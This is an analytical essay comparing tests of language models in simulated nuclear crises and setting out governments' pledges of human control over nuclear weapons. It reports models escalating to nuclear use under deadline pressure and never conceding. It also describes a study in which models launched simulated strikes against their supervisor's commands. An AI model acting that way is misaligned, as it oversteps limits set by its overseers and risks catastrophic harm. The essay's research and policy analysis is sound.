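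A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the game could only make things worse. There were 46 accidents, and they affected 18 of the 21 games. The objection is a fair criticism of any claim about what the models were willing to do. In a real war a garbled order might also stop a strike, which Payne's rule left out. The two accidental all-out wars also ended their games at once, so the models had no chance to respond.

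The first nuclear strike rarely made the other side back down. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. After actions at 450 and above, they de-escalated in 18% of cases according to the main text and 14% according to the appendix, which lists four cases out of 28. One more case would raise the appendix figure to 18%, so the small number of cases matters more than the discrepancy.

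The models de-escalated only by choosing less violent actions. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, one of which was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. The rules may partly explain this, because a game could end in a territorial victory, a surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. In the Taiwan games, by contrast, teams had ceasefire terms ready to offer, and most of the nuclear wars ended in some kind of deal.

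### 151 scenarios and one answer at a time

Jensen and Reynolds work at CSIS, which also helped to run the Taiwan games. They built their benchmark with colleagues there and at the company Scale AI. It contains 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half are about escalation, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

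In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Jensen and colleagues regard this as consistent with the nuclear taboo, but they worry that models recommending nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Part of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since some countries rely on early nuclear threats more than others.

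The answers were also unstable. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. On 24% of prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers when only the order of the options changed. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The researchers tested the effect of pressure by adding two sentences to the scenarios. One said that the country's survival was at risk, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, the sentences significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three models, by four to eight percentage points. This effect is modest compared with what happened in Payne's games when models faced defeat.

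### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the fear of retaliation. A model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, the model's leadership expected it to win, and a launch would eliminate Beta and win the contest immediately. The prompt did not mention civilians or moral considerations. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario.

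In one scenario Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, and in another the two sides were evenly matched. In the third Alpha was far ahead and did not need to launch. This third scenario tests the barrier most directly, because a player who held back gave up almost nothing. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of all three scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when it was losing and in no English runs of the other two scenarios.

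For some models, the language made a large difference. The table gives the share of runs in which two of them launched.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, far ahead | 53% | 13% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt, it launched in 37% of runs in the winning position if told to reason in Japanese, and in 93% if told to reason in English. The rate was 40% in the main test, which had no such instruction, so even a sentence with no moral or strategic content changed the result.

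Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims, and that models learn this emphasis from their training data. Sonnet's Japanese answers mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often than its English ones. In the winning position, 13 of its 30 English answers used moral language. Only one of those 13 recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. But a model already going to refuse might produce moral language to justify the refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which could also have introduced small differences in tone.

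Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so switching away from English is not a general safeguard. In the winning position, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run, nearly twice as often as in English.

### Why one model gives such different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three tests.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
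|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Less than 0.01% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a whole crisis | Crossed the 450 line in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against an enemy with no nuclear weapons | 100% of English runs |

One reason for the gap is what the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, but Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

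1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A model that almost never recommends using nuclear weapons in a single answer might therefore use them in half of its games. However, this cannot explain the results for GPT-5.2, because its rate in the benchmark implies only about a 0.3% chance of nuclear use per game.

Differences between the prompts explain more. Touchent's model had to win and was in the final round. Payne's players gained territory by escalating, and in 12 of his 21 games they also had a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line on all eight sides it played with a deadline, but on only one of the six it played without one. The benchmark had no score and no last turn. GPT-5.2 thus seems to have behaved fairly consistently across the tests, using nuclear weapons when the prompt defined victory and made defeat final, and rarely otherwise.

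Deadlines may not be the whole cause, because Payne's deadline scenarios also had higher stakes. In one, the enemy was about to attack, and in another, defeat meant the end of the player's regime. Either way, a test without such pressure could make a model look much safer than it would be in a crisis. A leader would face similar pressure after an attack warning or near the end of a losing war.

None of these tests shows what a model would do if it had real weapons. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model playing a game may just be following the rules, as a person might. Neither the benchmark nor Touchent's study gave the same questions to people, so they cannot show whether the models were more or less willing than human advisers to use nuclear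 weapons. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and software, so it might behave differently from the public versions.

The developers of the models in Payne's tournament have since released newer ones, but a search of recent research found no comparable tests of them. Better models might be more consistent or more likely to question a scenario, but they might also be better at following an instruction to win.

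### First decisions and later ones

Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The tests matter more immediately for models that advise people. These experiments suggest that the wording of a question could strongly affect the answer. An officer who asks how to avoid defeat before a deadline may get a recommendation to strike, while a colleague who asks what the country should do may get a milder one. A president could then decide whether to use nuclear weapons first without knowing that the advice depended on a junior officer's wording. His staff could inform him better by asking the question in several ways, running each version many times, and showing him how much the answers varied.

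These results give governments little reason to rely on a model's own restraint to prevent first use. That restraint was strong in the benchmark, weak in Payne's games and almost absent in most of Touchent's models.

Only Payne's tournament offers much evidence about decisions after first use, because the other two tests stop after a single answer. It doesn't suggest that these decisions are safer to hand over to a model than the decision to strike first. The models usually kept fighting after a nuclear strike, and never offered a concession. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although each was prompted to consider doing so, and models tended to treat their opponents' accidents as deliberate. In a real war, a government that had fired a weapon by mistake would urgently need to say so and be believed.

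Delegation also requires the model to stay within limits set by a superior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. A corps commander who did this would have broken the most basic rule of NATO's release procedure. The 12 models included Claude 3.5 and o1, which are now old.

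Inconsistent answers become more dangerous when many units use the same model. If 20 headquarters each ask their own copy about the same situation, and the model recommends a nuclear strike in one run out of five, at least one headquarters will almost certainly receive that recommendation, assuming the runs are independent. Similarly, at least one of 20 commanders cut off from their superiors would almost certainly exceed his limits. A human who has to approve each strike can still reject an outlier if he knows what the other 19 copies recommended, but if the copies can fire without approval, a single recommendation to strike is enough for a nuclear weapon to be used.

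## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. If they keep their word, none of them will let a language model launch a weapon on its own recommendation. But the promises differ on whether a human must also check the information that reaches the leader, carry out the order and decide when to stop. The Arms Control Association, which has collected the statements, found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put them into practice.

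### The wording

In June 2022 Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it made of AI. The word "political" seems to rule out military officers running a nuclear war alone. But a prime minister can reportedly use a letter of last resort to leave the decision to a submarine commander, which is hard to reconcile with the promise unless writing the letter counts as political control.

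That August the United States, Britain and France made a joint promise at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The promise covers work before the decision, such as judging whether a missile warning is real, and work after it, such as sending the order. They did not state that a human would make the decision itself, and seem to have taken that for granted.

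In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a general statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing and carrying out the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. If "in the loop" has the meaning the Pentagon gave it in 2012, a person has to authorise each specific target, so a president could not approve Pranay Vaddi's "option 1A" and leave autonomous weapons to find the targets.

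The words "initiate and terminate" cover the beginning and end of nuclear use but perhaps not the strikes in between. Suppose a president releases ten weapons on Monday and a commander wants to fire ten more on Tuesday. The promise covers Tuesday's strike if each strike counts as a new initiation, but not if "initiate" refers only to the first use on Monday. The drafters probably meant to cover all nuclear use, but an official who wanted to delegate later strikes could argue that the text allows it.

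The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026 but added the words "in all cases" and left out "all actions critical to". The Biden wording required a human at every critical step in informing the president, whereas one human somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The administration may not have intended any change, and the Arms Control Association treats the statement as a reaffirmation.

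When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, their statement called for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It did not mention the information used to make the decision or the steps that follow it. A year later, a Chinese white paper on arms control called for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Taking responsibility is a weaker requirement than deciding, because a leader can be responsible for a launch he never approved.

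Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its top leaders. Russia could say this even of Perimeter, because the general staff has to switch the system on and officers probably check whether its conditions are met. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, promised in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

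Pakistan told the United Nations that it supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. That statement stopped just short of a promise to follow the principle. But Pakistan also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did the United States, Britain and France. The *Blueprint* repeats the joint wording of 2022 almost exactly.

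The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-weapon states to declare that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

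### What each text covers

In this table, "yes" means the wording clearly covers a matter, and "unclear" means a government could argue either way. "No" means the text does not mention the matter, which is not the same as allowing automation.

| Text | First use | Later use | Carrying out the order | Information reaching the leader | Ending the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
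| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Execution only | Execution only | Yes | No | Unclear |
| China, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
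| India, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Pakistan, UN submission | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trump administration, May 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No government has limited its promise of human control to the first use of nuclear weapons. Most of the texts don't distinguish the initial decision from later ones, so they cover a commander's tenth strike as much as the first. Only the two American statements, which use the word "initiate", could be read to allow AI to make many of the later decisions, as Chris McGuire forecasts it would.

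The same two statements are also the only ones that clearly cover ending a war, perhaps because other governments thought this too obvious to mention. Ending a war is a separate task that can go wrong in its own way. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, for example, the language models never proposed a ceasefire.

### Section 1638 and delegated commanders

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person does, so an officer who watched a machine launch and didn't stop it would not meet the requirement. The automatic mode that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed would seem to break this rule, because nobody would have to act when the machine carried out the president's earlier choice.

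Vaddi reads the section as applying to commanders to whom a president has delegated nuclear decisions. The wording allows this, because a commander who fires under advance authority is carrying out the president's decision to grant it. A lawyer could argue that the commander has made his own decision and that Congress mentioned only the president. Vaddi's reading fits the section's purpose better, because under the narrower reading the rule would stop applying once the president could not reach his forces, which is when commanders would have most reason to hand choices to a machine.

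Even on Vaddi's reading, the section requires little. A commander who personally ordered the launch of thirty target-seeking weapons would have taken a positive human action without choosing any of their targets. Congress also wrote "should not" rather than "must not", and the section does not cover a president who acts on an AI's mistaken report.

### Why four governments voted against their own principle

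Mexico drafted resolution 80/23 and began consulting other countries about it in July 2025. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The votes against came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no country that has nuclear weapons voted for the resolution.

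In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise to keep humans in control.

Other countries shared this objection without voting no. The resolution mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament, but not that it could also make a false alarm less likely. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records that Australia supported the resolution but wanted more balance. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Switzerland voted in favour with a similar reservation, while Japan abstained. The resolution also doesn't prohibit any use of AI as long as humans keep control, so the lack of a paragraph on benefits explains a reservation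 or an abstention better than a vote against.

The resolution's requests to governments may have mattered more. It urges them to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to tell international meetings how they are doing so. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding text can create.

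The United States also objected more broadly to UN rules on AI. It voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning against "creating a global governance regime". Britain and France did not oppose the companion resolution, so their concern seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons.

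Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate told the committee that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions and should treat AI as part of the whole strategic balance. He called the resolution premature because countries had not agreed on what "AI" or "human control" meant, and thought any commitment without shared definitions would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

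Russia has a point about definitions, since "human control" could mean that a person approves every target or that a person once switched the system on. But Russia did not define "decisive role" either when it made its own promise a few months later. It had earlier opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Russia seems willing to promise human control in wording that it chooses and that only it interprets.

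According to RSIS, China abstained for reasons like those of the three Western powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how countries run those systems and what they disclose about them.

### Israel and North Korea

Neither Israel nor North Korea appears to have made any public promise about human control. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly announce how it would control them. North Korea's 2022 law includes a clause on an automatic nuclear strike, which suggests that it might not require a human decision for every launch. The two states' command systems are also among those outsiders know least about, so a promise from either would be particularly hard to check.

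### A human signature and what lies behind it

Many critics accept the principle but think that a government could keep its promise and still be in great danger. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) point out that an error can pass through a complex system and distort a leader's decision even with humans present at every stage. Operators may trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias, or distrust it when it is right. Saltini and Pan conclude that a promise to keep a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security".

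*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was now integral to his command's mission and helped it to analyse vast streams of data. Some of that analysis may be "critical to informing" a president, in which case the promises of 2022 require human control and involvement, but they do not specify how much. For example, an analyst who reads one summary of ten thousand signals is involved, but can't know what the software left out.

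Saltini and Pan would replace the question of who is in the loop with a limit on the chance of an accident, an idea they borrow from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of keeping each reactor's yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material below one in a million. Engineers could decide how to meet it. Saltini and Pan suggest that governments could agree to keep the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million.

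To check a system against this limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose that an AI invents a convincing missile threat once in ten years. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 100, the officers on duty fail to catch it one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in 100. The yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

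or one in ten million, which only just reaches the limit. Now suppose that the officers have come to rely on the AI and miss 40% of its errors, about the rate among students in Skitka and colleagues' flying experiment. The risk becomes

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.000004,

or one in 250,000, forty times the limit. The same officers sit in the same chairs in both cases, and a government could truthfully say of either system that it had a human in the loop.

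The main weakness of this approach is that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Reactor engineers have long records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody knows how often a president would act on a false warning. Several safeguards may also fail together, as with the training tape of 1979. Nobody could confirm a risk of one in ten million by waiting for accidents. Saltini and Pan admit that confident estimates may prove impossible, but they think finding this out would be useful, because governments would then know how little a promise of human control guarantees. Event trees can also show which safeguard matters most, even when the final number is unreliable.

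### The case for a narrow promise

The argument for a narrow promise is that governments might accept it. Biden and Xi were able to agree on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although they led rival countries and China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. A rule about warning systems would require the two countries to discuss how those systems work, which both keep secret.

Some supporters of AI in nuclear planning also want to keep the rule narrow because they see benefits in using machines for everything except the decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), the Heritage Foundation analyst who helped run the Azure Dragon war game, argues that humans should never let AI choose courses of action or targets. But he wants AI to predict how an enemy would respond to each option, and thinks it would be irresponsible not to use a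 model that predicts better than people do.

Peters gives the example of an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model might forecast a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A president who saw a combined 12% risk of nuclear war might well call off the raid. But no one could tell whether the true figure was 2% or 40%, because there have been no such wars to test the model against. Peters would treat the forecast as one input among several, though in a crisis it might be the only one with a number attached.

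The vote on resolution 80/23 partly supports the case for a narrow rule. The resolution applied to whole command systems, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Egypt, which supported the resolution, regretted that Mexico had made it much less ambitious to win broader support and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not backed it. But the United States, Britain and France had already made a similarly broad promise in their own words. They may object less to a broad rule than to other countries writing it and asking for reports on it.

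Any promise, narrow or broad, is very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles in silos, but software is easy to copy, hide and change. A government could remove a program before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. No country would let a rival examine the system that authenticates its launch orders, since the rival might learn how to block or forge them.

A rival could see one kind of violation without an inspection. An automated threat like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonia experiment works only if the enemy knows about it, so to make one, Vladimir Putin would have to announce that he had broken his promise. India and China, which both opposed nuclear use in Ukraine, could then use that announcement against him. A narrow promise might therefore help against automated threats, but it would not stop a government from secretly automating its retaliation.

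Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the decision, as Marshal Akhromeev apparently did when he rejected an automatic trigger. This makes the promise easier to believe, but it also means the promise changes little, because it mostly commits leaders to what they would have done anyway. A rule on the use of AI in warning and planning would make more difference, but commanders want more AI there, and governments are least willing to accept a rule on it.

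### Turning the promise into rules

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants the major nuclear powers to begin with a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. Their experts would then discuss technical barriers to stop an AI from taking any action that could lead to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check them.

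Kimball also proposes that governments move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This might reduce the danger more than any of his other proposals, because it would give a leader time to question a false report, whether it came from an AI, a faulty satellite or a tired officer. But the United States and Russia have kept the option of launch on warning for decades, and neither is likely to give it up for the sake of a rule about AI.

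Audits raise the secrecy problem again, though less severely if the auditors come from the same country. An American inspector with a security clearance could check whether officers look at the original sensor data, and report to Congress without revealing anything to China. This would not reassure China much, but it would help a president find out whether his own forces were keeping his promise.

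*Arms Control Today*, the magazine of Kimball's Arms Control Association, returned to the subject with two features in November 2026. One, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that countries need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. The other is about reducing the risks of adding AI to nuclear operations.

American and Chinese experts have been working on similar questions outside government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began organising talks between them in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that helps to run the talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the talks as a place to test ideas before governments have settled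 their positions, sustained by "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Members of the two delegations have published their proposals through Brookings, most recently in September 2026.

A second set of unofficial talks concerns "fail-safe" measures, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. According to NTI (2026), American and Chinese participants agreed to draw up a detailed work plan for 2025 and 2026, and planned a third meeting in Beijing around October 2026. They also discussed a possible workshop for all five NPT nuclear powers. For nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, they suggested talks led by whoever had the closest relationship with each one. That might be the most realistic way to approach Israel and North Korea, which are unlikely to make a public promise at the UN.

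### Talks between governments in 2026

Official talks have moved more slowly. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CNAS (2026) urged him to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to let experts on both sides start work on the details. In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the dialogue's September meeting, focused on general AI safety. Kimball wanted the two presidents to use their Washington summit that month to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems.

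In June 2026, UN members held their first meeting in Geneva on military AI in general, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions, but that the meeting reached no consensus on what to do. Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026), separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028. Those talks did not deal specifically with nuclear weapons.

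Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. It is not clear from public records whether members voted on a new text.

A government that wanted to go further could do so without waiting for a vote or a treaty. It could publish a list of the steps between a first warning and a launch at which a person has to act, and what that person can check without AI. The resolution calls for something similar and lets governments withhold whatever would endanger their security. Other countries, and the government's own officers, would learn more from even a short list than from the phrase "human in the loop".
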